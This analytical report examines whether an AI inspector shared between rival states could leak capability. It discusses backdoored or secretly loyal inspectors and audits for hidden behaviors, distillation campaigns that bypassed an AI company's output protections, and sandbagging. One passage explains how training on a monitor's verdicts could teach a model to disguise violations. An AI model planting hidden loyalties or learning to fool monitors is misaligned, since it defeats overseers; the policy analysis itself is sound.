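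This helps the lagging party less than it might seem. The lagging party would need examples already labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which it is unlikely to have until something has gone wrong. The proof also assumes that the examiner knows the training procedure, which the leader wants to keep secret. It does not cover flaws planted through the randomness of training or by changing the weights directly, and a supplier that controls the whole process could use either method. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data than about the supplier.

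The most thorough answer is for the two sides to train the inspector together. They would agree on the data and code, generate the random numbers jointly, and both watch the training. Neither side could then plant a flaw by controlling the process, although either might still plant one through the data.

Joint training would also transfer the most. The lagging party would have the weights and the recipe, and its engineers would gain experience working alongside the leader's. The leader would probably respond by keeping its best methods out of the project, which would weaken the inspector, possibly below the minimum level. There is little experience with joint development, even of simpler machines. MacArthur and colleagues reported in 2012 that joint development of warhead-measuring equipment had been only partly demonstrated.

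According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, even friendly evaluators have rarely, if ever, received basic documentation of how a developer trained its model. A rival state would ask for the full records.

### What audits for hidden aims have found

*AuditBench* gives some idea of how much trust each kind of access currently justifies. Its AI investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in about 36% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. Its average success rate across all tools was 22% on the hardest group of models to audit. One of the hidden behaviors was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a lagging party would fear from a rival's inspector.

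The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by late 2026 standards, so a better one might find more. But every model in the set had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an auditor would falsely accuse a model without one. That rate matters because false accusations could wreck an agreement as surely as missed violations.

The most successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts for the model being tested, which did not require access to the weights. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but they did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat on models given the stronger training against confessing. The leader could cite these results as a reason to keep the weights to itself.

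The lagging party could reply by citing a second study. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that standard outside tests detected none of the planted loyalties unless the auditors knew whom the model served, whereas a monitor that read the training data flagged planted examples. Both studies used fairly small models with deliberately planted behaviors, so neither settles what would work on a near-frontier inspector. Together, though, they suggest that the training data may be more useful to an examiner than the weights. That is awkward for the leader, because sharing the data would also share a large part of the know-how.

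### Simple machines and old chips

Warhead inspection takes a different approach, which is to make the device so simple that nothing can be hidden in it. The usual design is an information barrier, which analyzes secret radiation measurements internally and shows only a pass or a fail. Brotz, Polack and colleagues note in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* that such barriers help with certification but make authentication harder. An inspector who sees only a pass cannot tell whether the device measured anything. Geelhood and colleagues warn of a "hidden switch" that changes the result when the host sends a signal. Ordinary tests would miss it unless the host sent the signal during the test.

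*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that about thirty years of work had produced no information barrier that satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser built one from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped, while a modern processor has billions. A chip this limited leaves very little room for a hidden program. Its designers also worked in the 1970s, long before anyone thought of using it to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have built in a way to cheat.

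The device sorts the radiation from an object into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If $T_i$ is the count for the genuine warhead in range $i$ and $M_i$ is the count for the object under inspection, it calculates

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

A small result means a match. The measurement takes two or three minutes, and anyone who doubts the comparison can check the arithmetic by hand.

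There is no comparable formula for judging whether a research project will make AI more capable. Language models get their ability to judge this from their size and training. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 100 million weights for every transistor in a 6502, and nobody can say what each weight contributes. The nuclear guidelines also require removing unneeded functions, which is not possible here either. The ability to understand AI research is largely the same as the ability to do it, so removing an inspector's ability to do the research would probably also remove its ability to understand it.

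An old model could have one of the old chip's advantages. If a developer had published the model before anyone proposed the agreement, it could hardly have trained the model to overlook violations of that agreement. But the model would soon be too far behind the leader to audit its work. Another idea from warhead inspection, having each party supply part of the information barrier, has a similar problem. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host provide the hardware that handles secret data and the inspecting party write the program for it. With AI, that would mean running the lagging party's model on the leader's chips, and that model may be too weak to audit the leader's work.

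Some of the nuclear methods carry over. Brotz recommends checking equipment at each stage of development against something the parties already trust. One way is to confirm that the software on the device matches an approved copy bit for bit. This works for AI models, and could prove that the inspector in use is the one the parties examined. The other way is to compare what a component does with a written list of permitted functions, but nobody knows how to do that completely for a model's weights.

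The leader can therefore let its rival examine the program around the model, the computers it runs on and the identity of the copy without giving away much. Resolving the remaining doubts, which concern the model itself, requires access to the weights or training records, or a part in the training. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that agreements to transfer AI knowledge or resources depend on the sending state finding the risk of misuse tolerable. If the leader finds that risk too high, it will restrict the examination, and the rival will have less reason to believe the inspector's findings. Geelhood and colleagues concluded that if a party inspecting warheads cannot establish that the measuring system is credible, it would do better to save the money and simply trust the host's declaration.

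## Transfer through the inspector's answers and verdicts

The leader might keep the weights and training records and let the lagging party use the inspector only through an interface, sending in records or test cases and getting back reports or verdicts. The lagging party can benefit from these directly, for example by having its own training code checked for errors. It can also train its own model on the saved answers, so that it keeps some of the inspector's ability after its access ends.

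### How distillation works

AI developers call this kind of training distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

To distill an inspector, the lagging party would write many questions about whatever it wanted its own model to learn, such as finding flaws in research code. It would send them to the inspector and keep the good answers. Then it would fine-tune its model to give the same answers, test it on new questions, and collect more answers wherever the model was still weak.

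Fine-tuning needs a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. This number is the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the lagging party can see all of the teacher's probabilities, the loss for one answer can be

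$$L_{\text{full}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<n}$ is the part of the answer before position $n$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The loss is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities at every position.

Most users of an interface see only text, so they know which token the teacher chose but not what else it considered. The loss is then simpler:

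$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{n}\log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

Suppose the inspector gives the verdict "violation" a probability of 70%, "compliant" 20% and "unclear" 10%. With the full probabilities, one example trains the student to match the inspector's uncertainty about the case. With text alone, the example contains only the word "violation", and training pushes the student's probability for that word towards 100%. If the lagging party collected many answers to the same case, the student would eventually learn the same probabilities, but it would need far more data. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that "distillation" originally meant matching the probabilities, while people now mostly use it for training on text.

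Distillation from the full probabilities can take little data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used them to pass a preference for a particular animal from one small model to another. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. A preference is much simpler than a skill, though, so distilling the ability to audit research would presumably take more data.

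How much a student model learns also depends on whether the teacher explains its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 0.76% before fine-tuning and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers. When it trained on the written reasoning of three commercial models, it scored between 52% and 55%. Since it started below 1%, the model was probably not working through the problems at all, so much of the gain may have come from learning to write out the steps. On MATH, a harder set, training on final answers alone raised the score to 11.25%, and training on the commercial models' reasoning raised it to between 12% and 16%. An inspector that explains its findings therefore probably transfers more capability than one that only states them, but how much more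 depends on the task.

### The campaigns of 2026

The best evidence that rivals will do this on a large scale comes from the companies whose models they have used. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

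In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
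| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, but they cover different periods and not every exchange produced new training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3.4 million to clean up answers it had already collected.

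Some of the methods would also work against a shared inspector. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. A lagging party that received only short findings could ask the inspector to do the same with those findings, if it accepted open-ended questions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Each replacement for a shared inspector would likewise give the lagging party better outputs to train on.

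Anthropic had tried to make Claude's output less useful for training by returning a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. But each response also included a coded reference to the full reasoning, which Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn back into text in a new session. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A state could be at least as persistent in trying to defeat any plan that relies on limiting the inspector's output.

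Anthropic also ran its own distillation experiments and found that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, logical reasoning and work as an agent, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges had little to do with either. The September report gives no figures for these results. If they are right, the lagging party would gain more than auditing skill even from an inspector that answered only questions about audits, because the student model would also pick up some of the general reasoning behind the answers.

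### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

The American government agrees with Anthropic that the campaigns matter a great deal. In their joint September advisory on Chinese distillation (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI described the practice as the core of the accused companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

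China's Ministry of Commerce called the American charges groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not immediately respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

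There is also a dispute about whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3, which it released in 2026, from an American model. In July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence that it had, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how much the data improved the model.

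Several independent writers accept that distillation happens but think it matters less than the American companies say. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)* calls a frontier model's outputs an excellent way to start a model off on reasoning, but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access would be a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent companies. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* adds that the best open models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers.

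Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies. Its *2028* (2026) attributes their closeness to the American frontier to talent, evasion of chip controls and distillation, and asks for laws against the last two. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank that shares Anthropic's concern, is more cautious about causes. It notes that the campaign figures come from the companies themselves, and that benchmark scores cannot separate what Chinese companies learned by distillation from what they worked out on their own. Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, and the accused companies have little reason to publish the results.

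How much a shared inspector would add matters more than the size of past gains. If the lagging party can already distill the leader's public models, an inspector no stronger than those models adds little. But checking the harder rules requires an inspector close in strength to the leader's best unreleased models. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access seems to have protected these models so far, but a shared inspector of similar strength would give the rival government access to such a model.

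### Verdicts as a reward

The lagging party can also train on grades alone. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common form, each attempt changes the student's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_S(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_S(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would most quickly make the attempt $y$ more likely. The score is $r$, and $b$ is the average score for attempts at the same task. Suppose the student writes 16 plans for an experiment and the inspector accepts 4. Then $r$ is 1 for the accepted plans and 0 for the rest, so $b$ is 0.25. Training pushes the student towards each accepted plan with a strength of 0.75 and away from each rejected plan with a strength of 0.25.

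If the inspector rejects all 16, every term is zero and the student learns nothing. Verdicts therefore help most with tasks that the student sometimes gets right. They are valuable on these tasks even without training. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, and someone then only has to identify the success.

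Judging can be easier than producing because a judge does not have to find the solution. Anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 takes longer. A reader can also follow a proof they could not have invented. A judge can reject work after finding one serious error, whereas the author has to avoid them all. Choosing the better of two drafts may also take less skill than writing either.

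This advantage may be small for frontier AI research, since the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study missed many of the planted flaws. Where judging is easy, the lagging party can use its own models instead of the inspector's verdicts. The verdicts are most useful in hard cases, which require a strong inspector.

At least three of the accused companies used Claude as a judge. DeepSeek had it grade answers against rubrics (lists of criteria), so that it worked "as a reward model for reinforcement learning", in the words of Anthropic's February account. Zhipu had Claude judge its models' outputs and score its training data, and Xiaomi had it judge the quality of certain answers. In one of Zhipu's campaigns, the main teacher was another American company's model, and Claude mainly graded that model's answers. Anthropic does not report how much any of these companies gained from the grades.

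*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved a base model's reasoning more than copying through distillation did, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Its tests were in mathematics, though, where a program can often check the final answer. The result shows how useful good grades are, but not that an AI judge's grades for open-ended research would be good enough.

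A newer method combines grading with distillation. The student writes a text, and the teacher scores every token in it. Tang and colleagues describe a 2025 version from the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which the score for the token at position $n$ is

$$r_n = \log p_T(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) - \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

A token's score is positive if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. A 2,000-token report gets 2,000 scores instead of one. An inspector that returned these probabilities would be a much better teacher than one that returned only a verdict, even if it wrote nothing.

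All of this requires the lagging party to have the work that the inspector judges. It can use verdicts on its own projects as rewards, as well as verdicts on sample cases it wrote to test the inspector, but not verdicts on the leader's secret project, because it has no attempt there to reinforce. The danger grows with the number of cases that the lagging party can choose and submit.

A model trained on the inspector's verdicts also learns how to get the inspector's approval, which may include learning to disguise violations. If the lagging party submitted forbidden projects described as routine maintenance and rewarded its model whenever the inspector passed them, the model would get better at hiding violations. Having the inspector's weights would make this faster, but a large number of verdicts might be enough.

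### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The parties might try to prevent distillation by removing anything useful from the inspector's reports before the lagging party sees them, but some could remain. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers alone also developed a preference for owls. The same thing happened with code and with written reasoning.

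In those experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, if two models begin with the same weights and one is then changed, training the other to imitate it on any subject moves the imitator's weights in roughly the same direction. Blank and colleagues found that most of the effect comes from a single constant shift in the model's internal activity. The student learns nearly the same shift as the teacher, and undoing it removed more than half of the new preference. Another model represents owls by a different pattern of activity, so the same shift would mean something else or nothing in that model.

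Later papers disagree about what the effect requires. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* argues that it comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra numbers instead of all the weights. Tang and colleagues also got the effect by fine-tuning all the weights, and found that it does not strictly need a shared base model. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. When the models came from different families, they were 14% and 2.5 points.

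A leader's inspector and a lagging party's own model would usually be built from different base models, so little should transfer between them in this way. But the parties might build the inspector from an open model, such as one of the Llama models, so that both could examine its starting point. If the lagging party had built its own models from the same open model, they would share a base with the inspector, which would make this kind of transfer possible.

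People reviewing the inspector's reports would have trouble spotting the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, a family of small open models, the new numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, another family, they passed on 5% to 36%.

These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, and they do not show that a skill such as auditing code can pass through a list of numbers. The more immediate risk is to the lagging party. If the leader had given the inspector a hidden loyalty, a model the lagging party trained on the inspector's reports might acquire it too. That gives a careful government some reason not to distill an inspector it does not trust.

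### How much information passes

Different kinds of output carry very different amounts of information. This comparison covers 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts, 10,000 written reports and a campaign of the size that Anthropic described in February. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. For the other two, the comparison assumes that a report has 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens, and that an exchange in the campaign includes 1,000 tokens of output. Anthropic did not publish an average length, but NSA, CISA and FBI describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which is consistent with roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. The comparison also assumes that each token carries 2 bits, meaning that guessing it from the preceding text is as hard as picking one of four equally likely options.

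| Output | Tokens | Information | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 verdicts | does not apply | 10,000 bits at most | 1.25 kilobytes |
| 10,000 reports | 20 million | 40 million bits | 5 megabytes |
| 16 million exchanges | 16 billion | 32 billion bits | 4 gigabytes |

On these assumptions, the reports carry 4,000 times as much information as the verdicts, and the campaign carries 800 times as much as the reports. If only 1% of the cases are violations, most verdicts are easy to guess, so all 10,000 together carry about 100 bytes. The campaign's 4 gigabytes are only about half a percent of the 812 gigabytes in the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. If the reports came with full probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the lagging party would receive about a trillion numbers, although many would be close to zero and add little information.

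The quantity of data is only a rough guide to its value. Gigabytes of reports on missing log files would teach the lagging party very little, but ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item from a list of 1,024. If the items are ideas for training a better model, and testing each one would take a week on a large cluster, ten correct answers could save nearly twenty years of work on that cluster. Current models probably couldn't give those answers reliably, given how often they mispredicted the experiments in Shenoy and colleagues' study, but a stronger inspector might.

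The value also depends on what the student can nearly do already. In Taylor and colleagues' game, one correct answer was enough to undo the sandbagging because the model already had the ability. Ten thousand verdicts could have a similar effect on a model that occasionally produces good research plans but cannot tell which ones are good. They would be almost useless for a model that never produces a good plan, and the lagging party would learn more from a few detailed reports explaining how to write one.

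## Transfer through what the inspection reveals about the leader's systems

Besides its own abilities, an inspector could pass on what it learns inside the leader's data centers. Some of this would reach the lagging party through the inspector's findings, and some would get out earlier, while the parties were negotiating over what to test. Even an inspector with no skills worth copying could leak the leader's secrets, but a strong one is riskier because it understands more of what it reads and can explain it better. It might reveal a method, a test, the leader's worries, or just the fact that something works.

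### Findings that describe methods

If the inspector reports only the word "violation", the leader can deny it and other governments can't tell who is right. A convincing finding needs details. For example, the inspector might report that an unregistered project had older models write practice problems, kept the ones that a newer model solved about half the time, and trained the newer model on those. A competent laboratory could use that description to start work on the same method.

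Findings in the leader's favor can also help the lagging party. Suppose the inspector clears a suspicious project because all it does is halve the memory a model needs to serve customers. The lagging party then knows that someone has managed this, and which part of the system to look at.

The underlying records are even harder to share safely, because most of the data inspectors need for monitoring safety is also what developers use to build models. A training log helps confirm that the leader ran the declared job, but it also shows which settings the leader chose, what went wrong and what fixed it. Test scores recorded during training can show an inspector that a model is approaching a dangerous level, but they also show a developer which changes are working.

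Safety findings can unintentionally help improve capability. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers do this work largely to find out whether models are safe, but a few of their discoveries have inspired designs for more efficient models. Those models are no safer, but they particularly help developers with less hardware, such as Chinese companies under US export controls. An inspector that explained how the leader's model produced a dangerous answer might similarly reveal a design improvement that neither side had noticed.

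### Tests and ways of drawing out ability

Elicitation techniques get a model to perform at its best, and they often work just as well outside testing. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. This prompt is useful in evaluations, and some reasoning models now receive it as a standing instruction.

The test can also become training material. RAND points out that a developer could use a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to train a model to carry them out. Such a test might consist of a practice network, a goal such as reading a protected file, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. The program's result can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a developer with a few hundred of these tasks could train a model on them without having to build its own. Even without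 the tasks, a good way of measuring a dangerous capability helps a developer trying to build it, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

The lagging party has an honest reason to ask how the inspector elicited the model's capabilities. A report that the leader's model cannot plan a cyberattack is worth little if the inspector barely tried. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 50 has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only about a 2% chance of failing 200 times in a row. The inspector can safely disclose the number of attempts, but the result also depends on the prompts, the tools and any retraining, which the leader would want to keep secret. The lagging party would have to either trust that the inspector tried hard enough or be told methods that it could use to get more out of its own models.

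### Thresholds, question lists and state secrets

The terms a party proposes for a test show what it expects the test to find. Suppose a draft agreement bans any model that completes more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks on its own, and the leader asks to raise the limit to 40. The lagging party may guess that the leader already has a model that scores between 20 and 40. If the leader proposes many questions about AI systems copying themselves to other machines and few about chemistry, that could reflect what it has seen in its own models. The leader could add misleading questions to hide this, but the inspector would then spend time on questions that matter less.

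Tests in biology and computer security can also contain state secrets that have little to do with AI. Whoever grades an answer about making a pathogen more dangerous has to know the correct one, and may have learned it in a government defense program. The choice of questions is sensitive too, because a good test leaves out the steps anyone can look up and covers the ones most people fail at, which makes it a list of the real obstacles to making a weapon.

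A realistic hacking test may need software flaws that the software's makers don't know about, because a model could look up published ones. Intelligence agencies keep such flaws secret for use in their own operations. Once a flaw appears in a shared test, the rival can fix it on its own computers and use it against everyone who hasn't. The test's practice network raises a similar problem, because it is most useful when it resembles a real one. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating how much AI cyberattacks endanger a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would show a rival.

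Substituting harmless tasks for dangerous ones solves part of the problem. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) describes laboratory studies that measure whether an AI model helps people make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately than they could with published literature alone. Volunteers in these studies can work on a safe substitute, but someone has to choose a task of about the same difficulty, and explaining that choice to a rival could require explaining what makes the dangerous task difficult.

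### Knowing that something works

The lagging party can benefit from learning that the leader has succeeded, even if the inspector names no method. Suppose a research program would cost a company $200 million and be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. The company should fund it only if the chance of success is above 20%. Its researchers might put the chance at 10%, then raise it to 60% when they hear that a rival has succeeded. They still don't know how to do it, and they may lack the necessary data or chips, but the program is now worth funding.

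Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay about whether companies with less computing power can compete, calls this a "four minute mile" effect. In 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and another runner did it less than seven weeks later.

The best-known case in AI is the reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI started the trend with o1 in September 2024 (Meyer, 2025, *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner*). Only two months later, in November, DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model (*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*). According to *Reasoning Revealed*, this preview did about as well as OpenAI's preview of o1 on several mathematics and problem-solving tests and, unlike o1, showed its steps. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025 (*Brief analysis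 of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025), about four months after o1 and with comparable performance.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek was one of several laboratories that followed o1 within months, sometimes with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. It also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. These intervals start from the announcement, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before, so its competitors were further behind than these intervals show.

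This history doesn't show how much the bare fact was worth, because competitors had other help. OpenAI had said publicly that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its written reasoning, a large hint. Some competitors may already have been working on the same idea. Copying is another possibility. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text. One outside researcher found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it, while another could not be completely sure.

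DeepSeek then revealed far more than that fact by publishing R1's weights and a detailed paper about its training. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* describes a flurry of attempts to reproduce R1, and Meta reportedly set up special teams to study it. So a method seems to spread quickly when competitors know only that it worked and have a hint of how, and perhaps more widely when they have the instructions.

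Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew that it worked and knew its general design, but not its exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months, they came fairly close to reproducing it. The team's version scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original, and took roughly half as much computing to train.

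Epoch AI doubts that imitation could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. Even a laboratory that instantly understood a new method might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. Two of the Chinese companies Epoch AI looked at still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a lot for themselves. Leading companies also get ideas from what their smaller competitors publish.

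An inspection reveals the leader's success earlier than a product launch does. OpenAI's competitors could begin imitating o1 only when OpenAI announced it. The lagging party can start its own program up to six months sooner if an inspector examines a new kind of model six months before its release and the findings show that party that the approach works. It gains more if the leader never meant to release the model, and less if its own spies have already learned that the approach works. RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

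### How Bucknall and colleagues rate joint safety research

Bucknall and colleagues compared kinds of AI safety research to see which ones rivals could most safely work on together. They looked for four risks. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, including harmful ones; help a rival catch up with the leader; expose secrets about other strategic technologies; or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

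They then considered how these risks apply to verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They gave reasons rather than numerical scores, and the table condenses what they wrote.

| Area | Advancing AI in general | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing other secrets | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable by checking only claims that all parties already know | Possible, especially about chips and data center security | Backdoors that let a party fake compliance |
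| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal on topics that all parties understand | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics | No direct route, though parties may push standards that favor them |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but the effect may be small | Possible, but harder to hide on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Tampering, or misuse of computing power |
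| Evaluations | Unlikely except indirectly | Possible through elicitation methods and measures of progress | High for cyberattacks, low for topics such as biased content | Limited for shared question sets, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification mechanisms and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Their argument rests on the difference between confirming a claim and discovering something new. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verification method confirms or refutes that statement. Finding out what data went into a model when nobody has said reveals more. Verification can therefore be limited to information that both sides already have. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory to take pictures, but only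 with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They scored well because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Infrastructure, which includes shared computers and research software, is riskier because it has so many uses. Evaluations can reveal elicitation methods, and joint testing may require giving the partner special access to the models.

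Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk and leave the benefits of each for later work, so the ranking doesn't show where cooperation would achieve the most. They don't say that rivals should avoid the two harder areas.

### From joint research to a working inspector

The favorable verdict on verification is about developing methods together, and it covers only part of what a strong inspector would do in a rival's laboratory. Confirming that a certain number of chip-hours went to declared jobs is verification in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, because the inspector is checking a claim the leader has made. Reading research logs to see whether any project would make AI more capable is closer to evaluation, because the inspector is looking for things the leader has not disclosed.

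To do that, the inspector would need good elicitation methods and special access to the leader's models, both of which made evaluations one of the harder areas. The inspector would also be infrastructure itself, since a strong general-purpose model running on many chips could do plenty of other work. The more demanding the agreement, the more the inspection resembles the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated harder.

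The comparison with Open Skies also fails for this kind of inspection. A camera with an agreed resolution never records the finer details, so nobody can extract them later. An AI inspector has to read the code and logs in full before it can assess them. The parties can limit what it reports, but if those limits fail, everything it has read could leak.

Bucknall and colleagues do warn that human inspectors in a data center could learn about its hardware, weaknesses and security systems. To deal with backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. That could work for the software around an inspector, but the leader would be very unlikely to publish a near-frontier model so that others could check it for backdoors.

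Rivals could safely do some of the groundwork together, though. Bucknall and colleagues think jointly evaluating systems for monitoring and controlling AI does not seem to carry the same risks as jointly evaluating the models. Researchers from both countries could invent a research project, plant violations in its records, and measure how many of them an inspector built from an open model finds. If they repeated this with open models of different strengths, they could begin to measure the largest workable gap without using anyone's secret systems.

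### Agreeing on tests and withholding the results

Knight and Singer propose that the United States and China discuss how to look for dangers but not what they find. The two countries could compare ways of organizing teams that attack a model's safeguards, or safe procedures for laboratory studies. They could also discuss filters and other safeguards that work from outside the model. They would withhold their elicitation tactics, the biological and chemical details, and any method that requires access to a model's inner workings. Sheehan similarly suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if technical exchanges prove too risky.

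This arrangement would prevent many of the disclosures described above, and it suits countries that test their own models for their own reasons. It is less suitable for enforcing a limit, because an inspector who can't see the leader's results can confirm only that an agreed test took place. The parties can therefore enforce a promise to test but not a promise that no model will exceed a certain score.

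Even if the inspector reported only whether the model passed, the lagging party would learn from a failure that someone has built a model with the forbidden ability. OpenAI's competitors learned the same kind of thing from o1's release. If the inspections were monthly, a change from pass to fail would also date the leader's advance to within a month. The leader might refuse further tests to avoid this, but a refusal would make the lagging party suspicious and could break the agreement.

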